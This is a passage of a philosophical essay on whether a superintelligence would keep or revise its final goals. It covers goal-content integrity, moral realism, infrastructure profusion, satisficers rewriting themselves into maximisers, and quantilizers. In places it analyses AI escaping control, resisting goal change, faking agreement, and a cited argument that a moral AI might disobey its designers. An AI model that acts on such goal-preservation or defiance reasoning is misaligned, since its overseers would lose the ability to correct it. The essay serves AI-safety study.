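Müller and Cannon illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary Go program called AlphaGo+++. For the standard argument to work, the program must be able to think that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But it must be unable to conclude that it should avoid stabbing people because it hurts them, that winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery, or that some things are more important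 than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this line arbitrary. If the program can work out that banks are relevant to Go, they see no reason why it would never work out that its goal was worth examining.

They conclude that no notion of intelligence is both general enough to make a machine an existential risk and instrumental enough to stop it from reflecting on ethics. They don't conclude that AI is safe, because a highly capable instrumental system could still do great damage if people designed or used it badly. They also say they may have made a mistake somewhere.

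Müller and Cannon are right that just improving a Go program won't produce a world-conquering machine. But an AI might not need every human ability to escape control. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung notes that it could plausibly overpower humanity by being better than us in a few strategically important areas. The warehouse agent does need breadth, because to bribe a fire inspector it has to know about banks and inspectors as well as boxes. General intelligence as Müller and Cannon describe it also includes a readiness to let reflection change one's goals, but an agent could have the breadth without that readiness unless something links the two.

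### Able to reflect, but with no motive to change

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, because by definition it can do whatever we can. He also agrees that it would act on any new goal it adopted, since he takes an AI's goal to be whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would think about its final goal, but he expects it would hardly ever change that goal.

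Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for "better" is still the number of paperclips, so it compares how many there would be if it kept its present goal with how many there would be if it switched. Keeping the goal will usually lead to more paperclips.

Dung likewise distinguishes the ability to reflect from a motive to change. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world, but if its only final goal is to make paperclips, it has no motive to follow their advice or change its goal to match.

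This suggests an answer to the puzzle about AlphaGo+++. Häggström points out that being able to consider a thought does not mean being able to conclude that it is true. The program can consider whether killing all humans has negative utility. But if "negative utility" means winning fewer games of Go, the claim is false, and greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese.

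This argument depends largely on reading "utility" as the program's own score. Müller and Cannon presumably meant that killing everyone is bad, not that it makes the program lose games. Häggström accepts that an objective standard of badness would make a difference, but the program would also need some reason to care about that standard.

Bostrom calls the tendency to keep one's final goals goal-content integrity, and treats it as a case of instrumental convergence. It depends on which values the agent uses to judge the future. In a LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a commenter distinguishes two kinds of agent with formulas that we can write as

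E[Σ *V*₀(*s*ₜ)] and E[Σ *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ)]

Here *s*ₜ is the state of the world at time *t*, and E is the expected value of the total over all future times. An agent that maximises the left-hand total judges every future state by *V*₀, the values it has now, while one that maximises the right-hand total judges each state by *V*ₜ, the values it will have when that state arrives.

Suppose the warehouse agent is planning the next ten weeks and scores one point for each week that meets its goal.

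| Choice | Weeks with full shelves | Score by its present goal | Score by the goal it will have then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal of full shelves | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Adopt the goal of contented staff, and achieve it in 8 weeks | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Adopt a goal that any outcome satisfies | 0 | 0 | 10 |

An agent deciding whether to change its goal will keep the one it has if it judges the options by its present goal, and will switch to a goal it can't fail to achieve if it judges each option by the goal it would then have. Neither method leads it to choose contented staff as its goal, though most of us would consider that the best of the three.

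Some philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality only requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has at the time. If the agent gives up its goal of keeping the shelves full today, they may be empty next week, but by then it will no longer have that goal, so it never fails to pursue a goal it still has.

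A critic in the LessWrong discussion replies with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. If she doesn't press it, the critic says, she makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall but fails to do something necessary to get one.

The critic seems to have the stronger argument, but it makes little difference to what a maximiser would do. One of the paper's authors says in the discussion that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it, and that the paper argues only that dropping one is not irrational. A maximiser that judges the future by its present goal will therefore normally keep that goal, whether or not dropping it would be irrational.

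### When an agent would change its goal

Bostrom lists several exceptions. An agent might change its goals to win other people's trust. If suppliers refuse to deal with the warehouse agent because they expect it to cheat, it could make keeping its promises a final goal and let them inspect its code. It might also change its goals to please or frustrate people who want it to have different ones. It could have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent that acts from compassion. Or it might drop part of a complicated goal that takes more memory to store than it is likely to be worth, such as a clause about what to do with the boxes if a meteorite lands in the car park.

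Häggström also imagines a more powerful AI capturing the paperclip maximiser and ordering it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it agrees, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. If it refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip in sight. The maximiser gives up its original goal because doing so will lead to more paperclips.

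In most of these cases, the agent changes its goal because its old goal recommends the change, not because it has seen that the new one is worthier. The agent that wants to become compassionate is the exception, because its designers gave it a standard for judging its other goals.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine couldn't give up its goal of making paperclips. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal couldn't have been just to make paperclips. It must have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then pursue that". He later admitted that this answer is a little circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a final goal that no amount of reasoning will change, which is what the critics deny.

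His reply does suggest how people might build a machine that could change its mind. They could give it the clause about worthier goals from the start. But they would then have to get the meaning of "worthier" right, and they would face Yudkowsky's problem with the smiling faces again.

### People do change their aims

People reconsider what they live for, usually without being coerced. Any theory that intelligent agents protect their final goals has to explain this.

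Bostrom suggests that we often let our goals drift because we don't know precisely what they are. Someone who leaves the law to teach may be discovering what she wanted all along. But he accepts that people sometimes change the goals themselves. A couple who don't particularly like children may decide to have one because they can predict that they will love it for its own sake. He thinks such people may already want to become people who care about someone else, or want a life that includes being a parent.

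Dung offers two replies. First, we could treat basic biological drives as humans' real final goals, and nobody reasons their way out of needing food or oxygen. Second, humans may differ from AI systems, whose goals may come from a training process independent of their reasoning.

The appeal to biological drives is partly persuasive, since a hunger striker can refuse to eat but can't decide to stop feeling hungry. However, this appeal would turn friendship and justice into mere means of staying fed, and few people would accept that as an account of what they care about. The suggestion that humans and AI systems differ is more promising, though it needs evidence about how training works.

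Häggström is less impressed by human flexibility. He sees it as a symptom of confusion about what we want, which leads us to try one life goal after another and makes us easy to influence. A paperclip maximiser would know exactly what it wanted. He thinks one of its closest human counterparts is a drug addict who robs his elderly mother to pay for heroin.

The addict is an awkward example because many addicts hate the desire they act on, so they have a standard by which to condemn their own goal, and the maximiser has none. People usually have several aims and can use any of them to criticise the others. That may explain why we can revise our aims, without the ability having to come from intelligence alone. An agent with only one aim would have no other aim to criticise it with, even if it were more intelligent than us.

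### Petersen's argument from vague goals

The philosopher Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that even an agent with one aim might have to work out what it should want, because almost any interesting aim is vague. If a machine's goal is to maximise paperclips, do staples count? Does a clip count if it is 20 nanometres long, or if it would snap when used? Does it count if the machine has turned all the paper, and all the people who might have used the clip, into more paperclips? If paperclips have to be useful, the machine is much less dangerous. Programmers can't settle every such question in advance, so the machine must learn the details of its own goal.

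But it is hard to see how anything could learn a final goal. If the machine changes its goal for a reason, that reason must come from a deeper standard, which was its real final goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma, and Häggström's answer to Lindenfors relies on the same idea.

People nonetheless seem to change their goals. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to value warmth and good cheer above money, we think his values have changed and he is better for it. Even if he had always wanted happiness and had now found a better way to get it, "happiness" is so vague that working out what it consists of is hardly different from choosing a new goal.

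Petersen therefore turns to specificationism, the view that part of practical reasoning is making specific those aims that are too abstract to act on. The agent looks for a version of its aims that fits its other aims, its plans and its beliefs about the world, any of which it may revise. He thinks this standard of coherence has enough content to guide an agent but is too formal to count as a further goal.

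Coherence alone won't make an agent good. Petersen accepts that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could seek to maximise suffering, so he adds an argument about identity. To carry out a long plan, an agent needs its future selves to cooperate. A machine that can copy, split and rewrite itself will find no sharp line between a future self and a separate descendant that carries on its goal. Petersen, borrowing Bostrom's phrase, says both belong to the same "teleological thread".

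Petersen then traces the machine's goal back to its designers, who wanted paperclips for holding paper together. Their aims grew out of other people's aims, with no sharp lines between them. He thinks a machine that tried to make all these aims cohere would be doing something very like ethical reasoning. If the warehouse agent reasoned this way, it would ask what its boxes were for, learn that the company had stopped selling paperclips, and let the stock run down.

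The weakest step in Petersen's argument is the one from descendants to designers. An agent has an obvious reason to care about its descendants' goals, because they will carry out its plans. Its designers' wishes explain how it came to have a goal, but people can understand what natural selection favoured without adopting that as their own purpose. Petersen could answer that human drives are already definite, while a vague goal has to be completed somehow, and the designers' wishes are an obvious place to look. But the machine could also complete its goal by counting billions of tiny, flimsy paperclips, which would be coherent and give it a much higher score.

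Petersen also admits that the argument doesn't cover simple goals. If programmers defined a paperclip exactly by its alloy, shape and size, a superintelligence that maximised the number of those objects would leave us "in serious trouble". He thinks each of his claims is plausible but much less likely to be true together with all the others, and he puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. Six independent claims that were each 82% likely would have about that chance of all being true.

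Petersen's figure is modest given that the argument is his own, but he describes how reflection might improve an agent's goal without assuming that the agent already cares about ethics. His account is most plausible for agents with many half-formed aims. Systems that learn from human writing may fit that description better than the classic paperclip maximiser does.

### If there are moral truths

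Goal preservation depends on the agent having no standard for judging its goal except the goal itself. Moral realists think there is another standard. They believe some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks or wants, and a superintelligence might discover this the way it discovers facts about physics.

Müller and Cannon suggest that people who worry about AI could avoid their objection by denying that any goal is better than any other. But they say that someone who denied this could call human extinction a risk only according to their own ethics, and couldn't discuss the matter with people who disagreed. Häggström calls this a straw man, because he is very sceptical about moral realism but argues about ethics almost every day.

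He nonetheless admits that most of his reasoning would fail if three things were all true: moral realism is correct, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover the moral truths, and an agent that knew them would act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

Philosophers often defend the last part with moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right must have some motivation to do it. But a stronger desire for paperclips could override that motivation.

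Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers to show how common these views are among specialists in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. Of these specialists, 65.35% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 25.88% towards anti-realism. For internalism the figure was 41.18%, and for externalism, which denies that moral judgement must bring motivation, it was 44.80%. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% of metaethicists would hold both realism and internalism. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably smaller.

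The LessWrong post *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* argues that a superintelligence is likely to be moral. Its premises are that more intelligent agents tend to have more true beliefs, including true moral beliefs if there are any, and that believing something is wrong tends to discourage an agent from pursuing it. The post acknowledges that this doesn't rule out a paperclip maximiser among all possible designs.

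One commenter replies that these are only tendencies, which may be weak and may compete with others. They might dominate at the highest levels of intelligence, but an AI "just able to disempower humanity" could be far below those levels. This seems right, because even if cleverer agents are more often good, we can't infer from that how good the first dangerous one will be.

### Dung's unmoved machine

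To make the argument from moral truth as strong as possible, Dung assumes a strong form of internalism, in which sincere moral judgements always motivate the person who makes them. Weaker forms apply only to people who are, for example, psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

He then considers amoralists, people who understand morality very well in theory but don't care about it. An example would be a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent advice but has never felt any inclination to follow it. Strong internalists don't usually deny that she could exist, but they say she isn't making a genuine moral judgement when she calls killing wrong. She may only be repeating what other people call wrong, or she may not really have grasped the concept.

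Strong internalism doesn't rule out a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the machine wasn't making a sincere moral judgement, which, as Dung remarks, "is not comforting".

A realist could object that a machine unable to make real moral judgements lacks an important kind of knowledge, so it isn't a superintelligence. But this only changes what we call the machine, as Mitchell's definition of intelligence did. Lacking that knowledge would protect us only if it made the machine worse at something it needed in order to be dangerous.

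Dung says that critics of the orthogonality thesis must show that an agent can't have or learn certain problem-solving abilities unless it has particular final goals. The philosopher Peter Railton has proposed that sensitivity to evidence and sensitivity to ethical considerations may develop together. If this held for machines, it could provide such a connection between abilities and goals.

### A recent defence of moral convergence

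In *Against Coercion*, the philosopher Maria Sekatskaya (2026) argues that an AI might come to share our values without anyone forcing it to. If moral truths are like mathematical ones, humans, machines and extraterrestrials could all discover them, just as they could all prove the same theorem. She thinks this gives us "a decent chance" of agreement with AI, but not certainty, because nobody knows what the moral truths are or how to discover them.

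We can't see or weigh moral facts, but a superintelligence might still know them, just as it would surely know about prime numbers, which we can't see or weigh either. Morality may differ from mathematics in how errors come to light, though. Mathematicians can often expose a false claim by deriving a contradiction from it, but someone with terrible values may have no contradictions to find, as Petersen's Caligula shows. A machine that started with the wrong moral assumptions could therefore reason flawlessly and never give them up.

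Sekatskaya also says that recognising an obligation doesn't compel anyone to fulfil it. A free agent can break a moral law, unlike a physical one, which is partly why we praise and blame people. On her view, a machine that found the moral truth would follow it voluntarily. It might also disobey us, because a moral agent would have a duty to reject its designers' values wherever they were mistaken.

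She thinks agreement is possible even without objective moral truths. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies because both had to swim, and intelligent social beings may arrive at similar rules because they have to cooperate. A species whose members freely killed one another would probably die out. But this argument, like Pinker's about fair terms, weakens once an agent no longer needs anyone else.

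Sekatskaya herself considers the problem that a superintelligence able to rewrite its own code might delete its concern for people as soon as that concern became inconvenient. To explain why it might not, she imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would make us stop caring about babies. Most of us would refuse it, even for a reward and with no risk of punishment, because we care about babies and don't want to become people who might hurt them.

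Much the same reasoning keeps a paperclip maximiser pursuing paperclips, but here it works in our favour, because an agent that truly cared about people would have good reason to keep caring. But that agent refuses the pill because of values it already has, so the example doesn't show how an agent with a worthless goal would acquire better ones.

Sekatskaya makes the hopeful outcome depend on two further conditions. The AI must wholeheartedly identify with its values, and people must recognise it as an agent with rights, because she expects that machines we control by threats will fake agreement. Legal rights may not make a superintelligence kinder. Sekatskaya also doesn't claim that intelligence alone would be enough.

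### Would a moral machine show restraint?

Even a superintelligence that discovered the moral truth and followed it might not have what most people would call a sense of proportion. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) points out that a utilitarian AI would want people to be happy, but might decide that humans use too much space and energy and that replacing them with AIs would produce more pleasure. A Kantian AI, which treated every reasoning being as an end, would have a duty not to lie to us or kill us, but it wouldn't necessarily care whether we flourished.

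Bostrom has discussed the most extreme utilitarian case, in which only the total amount of pleasure matters. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to convert all available matter into hedonium, the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so we would all die. Häggström recounts that Bostrom suggested a compromise in which almost the whole accessible universe becomes hedonium and we keep the Milky Way.

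A hedonium maximiser has the same structure as a paperclip maximiser, although its goal is easier to defend. Whether it would know when to stop depends on what the true morality requires. If that morality includes respect for people's lives and choices, an agent that followed it would have firm limits, but if more pleasure is always better, the agent would never have enough.

Müller and Cannon accept that some arguments favour human extinction as the ethically best outcome, though they don't advocate that view. They say this view would undermine the spirit of calling extinction a "risk". Many people would still want to hear about it beforehand.

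### What each side still has to show

Anyone who expects a superintelligence to abandon a pointless goal has to explain what would motivate it to do so. Müller and Cannon give good reasons to think it could examine its goal, but they also need to show why doing so would change what it wants. Moral realists could explain this by showing that moral knowledge motivates an agent strongly enough to override its other desires. They would also have to show that the agent would gain this knowledge before it became dangerous, and that moral truth is compatible with humanity's survival.

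Those who expect a superintelligence to keep its goal still have to show that it would have one clear goal and judge the whole future by it. The goal-preservation argument is very strong for an agent like that. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examined four challenges to the theory behind the argument, including moral realism and the messiness of human motivation. He found them "far from conclusive", but he thought they justified caution about the theory's predictions until it had firmer foundations.

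The messiness of human aims may be the most important of these challenges. An AI that learns from people may pick up many loosely connected aims, along with some of our willingness to reconsider them. That would make it less likely to pursue paperclips without limit, but it would also make its good aims less secure, because it might argue itself out of those too.

Häggström doesn't think we need to settle the philosophical question before taking the risk seriously. Suppose someone would put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% if intelligence didn't tend to make machines moral. If they also think there is a 30% chance both that intelligence reliably makes machines moral and that moral machines would spare us, their estimate falls to 0.7 × 10%, or 7%, which is still far too high to ignore.

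Following a suggestion from Armstrong, he also describes a possibility between the two positions. We can picture an agent's goal as a point that moves as the agent reflects, until it settles somewhere. It could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, and will always settle in the same place if the Moral Realism Tall Order is right. The intermediate possibility is that there might be a limited number of resting places, some much better for us than others. Designers would then need to find out where these were and start the agent's goal close enough to a good one that reflection would move it there.

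## Why is "enough" hard to write into a goal?

Designers who don't want to rely on a machine to improve its own goal could give it a modest one from the start, with an apparent stopping point, such as "Make exactly one million paperclips". In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a machine with this goal might never stop working, for the same reason that his maximiser with 32 paperclips could go on checking them. The machine's cameras may be faulty or its memories false, so it can always become a little surer by building more equipment to check with. Bostrom calls this outcome infrastructure profusion, which EA Forum's *Infrastructure profusion* defines as turning large parts of the accessible universe into infrastructure for some goal, at the expense of humanity's long-term potential.

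### What one more count is worth

Suppose the warehouse agent's utility is 1 if 1,000 boxes are on the shelves and 0 otherwise. After counting the boxes once, the agent is 99.9% sure that they are all there. A second count would catch nine in ten of any mistakes the first count missed, and the agent would replace any missing boxes, so it could then be 99.99% sure. Its expected utility would rise from 0.999 to 0.9999, a gain of 0.0009.

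| Number of counts | Chance that the stock is right | Gain from the latest count | Gain if each count costs 0.001 | Gain if each count costs 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | | | |
| 2 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 | −0.0001 | 0.0008 |
| 3 | 0.99999 | 0.00009 | −0.00091 | −0.00001 |
| 4 | 0.999999 | 0.000009 | −0.000991 | −0.000091 |

If counting again has no downside, the agent will do it to gain another 0.0009. Each further gain is a tenth of the one before, but it is never zero, so the agent has no reason to stop. Arbital's *Mild optimization* makes the general point that if an agent can always improve its prospects a little by using one more erg, a tiny unit of energy, it will use up all the energy it can reach.

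A small penalty for each count would make the agent stop. If the penalty is 0.001, the second count loses more than it gains, so the agent stops after the first. If it is 0.0001, the agent stops after two. Similarly, if the directors would pay £10,000 to avoid a shortfall, they wouldn't spend £10 in wages on a second count, because it is worth only £9 to them. Bostrom accepts this, and makes his claim only for an agent that loses nothing relevant by running further tests.

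But the agent stops only because somebody told it what a count costs. Suppose it can make the staff recount the boxes in their lunch break without pay. The second count then costs the company nothing, so it is worth the full 0.0009 and the agent orders it, followed by a third and a fourth. The designers could put a price on lunch breaks, but the agent will look for the cheapest way to count, which will often involve some harm that nobody priced. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a maximiser that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A trading fee would make it trade less, but it still wouldn't take the risk of a crash into account.

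Checking may not cost a powerful agent anything it cares about. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that "a cost is something you don't want", so anyone who says that resources will cost a superintelligence little is assuming something about its desires. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow doesn't value the money more than the time it would take to get it. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that costs fall automatically as intelligence rises, but it doesn't show that an agent would have any desires that checking interferes with.

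People have many desires, which is largely why they don't count paperclips for ever. A manager who keeps recounting the stock will eventually stop because she wants her dinner. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that a superintelligence would also have many complicated preferences that nobody could foresee. If they are right, it probably wouldn't spend for ever checking that it had satisfied one of them. But it might use up the planet just as thoroughly in pursuing the others.

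The certainty argument also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales examines a simple argument that advanced AI will behave as if it does, because others could otherwise exploit it. But Bostrom notes that an agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability loses little if it never expects to meet a clever bookmaker who could take its money. An agent that rounds 0.9999 up to 1 and goes on to its next job also seems to lose little, since hardly anyone could profit from the rounding, and it would save a great deal of counting. It is harder to say whether people can build an agent that keeps rounding as it improves itself.

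### Goals limited in time, place or effort

The argument doesn't apply to some goals, because further effort can't help achieve them. Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Developing new technology or hoarding resources would only delay the delivery. But once the milk is in your fridge, speed no longer matters, and the agent could keep checking indefinitely that it really brought milk. "Bring a quart of milk within ten minutes" is a safer goal. After ten minutes, nothing the agent does can change whether it succeeded, so it gains nothing by checking again.

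The warehouse agent can't have a deadline like that, because it has to keep 1,000 boxes in stock every day. Needing to do so tomorrow gives it some reason for restraint today. After six counts, the chance of a mistake is one in 100 million. If the agent seized the building next door to house more counting machines, the chance of the directors or the police shutting it down would be far higher, and then there might be no boxes tomorrow. But the gains from protecting the stock shrink more slowly than the gains from recounting it. Fire and theft threaten the stock much more than miscounting does, and an agent strong enough to ignore the police could go on reducing those risks for a long time.

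Limiting a goal to one place may not limit how many resources an AI collects. Bostrom considers a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It would still have reason to collect resources elsewhere, to work out better uses for the planet and build stronger defences around it. After it launched one self-replicating probe, collecting more would take almost no further effort, so even a marginal benefit would justify it.

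Bostrom argues that impatience wouldn't stop such an agent either. Suppose it values resources less the further in the future they are. Whatever a probe launched in 100 million years would collect is worth almost nothing to the agent today. But it discounts the resources needed to launch the probe by the same factor, so the launch remains worthwhile.

Limits on effort seem more promising. In *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book, one participant suggests capping the computing time, energy and space that an AI may use to make paperclips, and letting it stop when it is, say, 89% to 95% sure of success. The participant adds that Bostrom considers similar ideas but still thinks such an AI would be extremely difficult to constrain. Part of the difficulty is deciding whose effort counts, since an agent with a daily allowance of ten kilowatt-hours might persuade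 the staff to use their own electricity on its behalf.

Another participant would ask for ten paperclips made without disturbing the world "or in any way preventing it from going on as usual". The participant argues that an AI that can understand the first half of this request can understand the second. That is probably true, but a maximiser still could never be completely sure that it had left the world as usual, so it would have a reason to keep monitoring it.

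Several limits together work much better than any one of them. An order for 1,000 boxes by Friday, for at most £5,000, gives an agent little reason to do anything after Friday. Many jobs can take this form, and companies have an ordinary reason to prefer it, since they would have to keep paying to run a machine that never finished. But the stationery company also wants someone to run the warehouse next year, and if it splits that work into small orders, someone still has to decide what the next order should be.

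### Sharadin's objection

All this assumes that an agent has a reason to do whatever makes its goal more likely. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin accepts that agents have reasons to do what promotes their goals, but asks what "promotes" means. If it means making success more likely, we need to know what the action is being compared with.

Sharadin concludes that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative. Suppose Artie has applied for a job. Writing to the head of department rather than the college president promotes Artie's goal if a letter to the president would ruin Artie's chances, but writing to the head rather than the dean does not if either email would work equally well. Doing nothing can't be the standard alternative, because Artie might get the job only by doing nothing further. Doing nothing would then be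 the best way to promote the goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing would. The standard also can't be whatever Artie would otherwise have done. If an email to the head would secure the job, it surely promotes the goal, even if Artie would otherwise have sent an equally effective email to the dean.

This matters because an agent can have a reason to do something frightening only because the alternative is strange. For almost any goal a man called Brett might have, he would do better by eating people than by eating poison. That doesn't mean we should avoid Brett, because he will rarely face that choice. Sharadin grants that almost any agent has a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than none, but thinks this is harmless as long as moderate resources are also available. A reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate resources would be dangerous, but Sharadin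 denies that most agents would have one. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum now at the corner shop is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

The objection is strong against the claim that more resources promote nearly every goal. It is weaker against the certainty argument, where the alternative is already specified. Counting again rather than stopping raises the chance of a full stock from 0.999 to 0.9999, so it promotes the agent's goal in Sharadin's sense. The gum example also depends on the two chances being exactly equal. A million dollars might help if the shop were shut, and a maximiser with no other goals would take that into account.

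Sharadin also thinks that reasons of this kind are usually extremely weak, and the arithmetic supports this, since anything the agent minds by as much as 0.001 outweighs the reason for a second count. Bostrom and Sharadin could agree on every number here and still disagree about whether a superintelligence would have any reason against the second count.

### Satisficing, and why a satisficer might not stay one

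One response is to build a machine that satisfices, or settles for a good enough option, as Simon said people do. Arbital's *Other-izing* notes that a real machine couldn't maximise perfectly anyway, because no computer can work out the expected utility of every possible action.

Designers can put the standard for "enough" in the agent's goal or in its decision rule, and the choice affects when the agent stops. The agent we have been discussing has the standard in its goal, so it gets full marks for 1,000 boxes and nothing extra for 1,001. It keeps counting because it still maximises the chance of full marks. If the designers instead use a decision rule that accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95, the agent is a true satisficer and may stop after one count.

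The satisficer may stop, but nothing requires it to. A plan with armed guards and a million recounts also scores more than 0.95, so the satisficer could choose that one. The rule also permits pointless failure. Given a plan with an expected utility of 0.98, the agent could follow it 97% of the time, do nothing otherwise, and still meet the standard, because 0.97 × 0.98 is just over 0.95. Arbital remarks that people would find this disturbing in an AI that was otherwise on their side.

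A more serious problem, which Armstrong (2011) identified in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, is that a satisficer able to rewrite its own program might turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser with the same utility function always takes the option with the highest expected utility, so it would expect to do at least as well as the satisficer. Becoming one is therefore a way for the satisficer to meet its standard, and it may be easier than working out a complicated plan. Armstrong concluded that, without very careful rules against this, we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

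One of Armstrong's readers described a case in which a satisficer has to become a maximiser to meet its own standard. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips, and she is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her standard. If she became a maximiser, she would hold out for ten and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Another reader pointed out that she needn't rewrite herself if she can choose a whole strategy in advance, because she can plan to refuse the nine. But she would then already be behaving like a maximiser.

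Other readers objected that a satisficer whose prospects already meet its standard has no reason to change. They are right about that agent, and "want" in Armstrong's title is too strong for it. Its standard allows it either to become a maximiser or to stay as it is. But the standard also allows it to build a separate maximiser to do the work, which might carry on after the standard had been met.

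The designers also can't easily tell the agent to stay satisfied. Armstrong considers a rule that its expected utility must never again fall below the standard. Once the agent had reached the standard, it could obey the rule by blinding itself or switching itself off, because it would then never receive evidence that lowered its expected utility. The warehouse agent, for example, could count 1,000 boxes and then shut off its sensors.

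The underlying problem is that a satisficer's rule determines which plans are acceptable but not which of them to choose. Armstrong returned to the subject in a March 2015 post, *Satisficers' undefined behaviour*, listed in LessWrong's *Satisficer* index. People choose among acceptable plans out of habit, laziness and concern for others, which usually leads them to something ordinary, and a machine would need some equivalent of these.

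### Painting one car pink

Mild optimisation means pursuing a goal without searching for the most extreme way to achieve it. In the standard example, someone asks a powerful AI to paint one car pink. We want it to paint the car and stop, rather than fill galaxies with pink cars to be slightly surer that at least one is pink.

Arbital distinguishes this from having a low impact, which means changing little in the world apart from the car. An AI that tried as hard as possible to have a low impact might behave bizarrely. It would search for ways to improve the twentieth decimal place of its impact score, and would probably find any subtle flaw in the score. A mild optimiser would get the impact fairly low and leave it there. But mildness alone isn't enough, because some easy way to paint the car might also wreck everything else. Arbital therefore recommends an AI with a small goal, a low impact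 and a mild way of pursuing both, which might "just paint the damn car pink and then stop".

This describes the desired behaviour very well, but doesn't explain how to produce it. One difficulty is measuring how hard an agent is trying. A brilliant but lazy AI might find that the easiest way to get a car painted was to build a second AI to do it. The first would make little effort, but the second might make an enormous one. A mild optimiser would therefore have to count the effort of everything it set in motion, which is hard to define. A rule against creating anything that optimises would forbid a great deal of harmless engineering, because even a thermostat pushes part of the world towards a particular state.

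The design also has to survive changes that the agent makes to itself. Arbital calls a way of choosing reflectively consistent if an agent that uses it would approve of building a successor that uses it too. It is reflectively stable if the agent would approve only of successors that use it. Satisficing is consistent but not stable, because a satisficer would accept either another satisficer or a maximiser as its successor. Arbital lists finding a stable and practical alternative as an open problem.

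### Taylor's quantilizers

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the best-known candidate, the quantilizer, in 2015 while working at MIRI. A quantilizer starts from a collection of actions that its designers trust, such as the things people would normally do, each weighted by how often they would do it. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction *q* of them and picks one at random.

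Suppose the company asks how a large number of managers would look after the paperclips.

| Plan | Share of managers who would choose it | Chance that the stock is right |
|---|---|---|
| Order every month | 50% | 0.95 |
| Order every month and count once | 40% | 0.99 |
| Keep spare boxes and count twice | 9.9999% | 0.9999 |
| Buy the factory and post armed guards | 0.0001% | 0.999999 |

A maximiser buys the factory, because that plan has the highest score. A satisficer with a standard of 0.95 might choose any of the four plans. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 keeps the top 10% of managers, those in the last two rows, and copies one of them at random. It almost always keeps spare boxes and counts twice, which is better than most managers would do. One manager in a million would buy the factory, so the quantilizer does so one time in 100,000.

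That tenfold increase is the largest possible for any action. If people would choose action *a* with probability D(*a*), and the quantilizer chooses it with probability Q(*a*), then

Q(*a*) ≤ D(*a*) / *q*

because the quantilizer throws away most of the actions and shares out their probability in proportion among the rest. The same limit applies to expected harm. Whatever harm people would do on average, including harm that nobody thought to measure, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 does at most ten times as much. With *q* = 0.01, the factor is 100. MIRI reports Taylor's proof that no other method does better while keeping harm within the same limit.

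This improves on the cost term because the designers don't need to list the harms, only to know that people seldom cause them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to choosing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random choice is very likely to be safe, even if we can't be sure about any particular apple, whereas an agent that searches hard for some special quality might end up choosing only from the bad ones.

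Quantilizing also partly answers Armstrong. Although maximising is a good way to satisfice, it isn't generally a good way to quantilize. If managers hardly ever hand the warehouse over to an all-powerful maximiser, the quantilizer will hardly ever do so either. But this protection would weaken if managers made a habit of handing their work over to other AI systems.

*Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted distributions come from, which is probably the method's greatest weakness. A record of real managers' actions will include some fraud, and fraud may score very well. Choosing evenly from all physically possible actions would be much worse, since most of them reflect no human habits at all. The power-seeking results in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) cover quantilizers, so choosing randomly among the top options is not a safeguard by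 itself.

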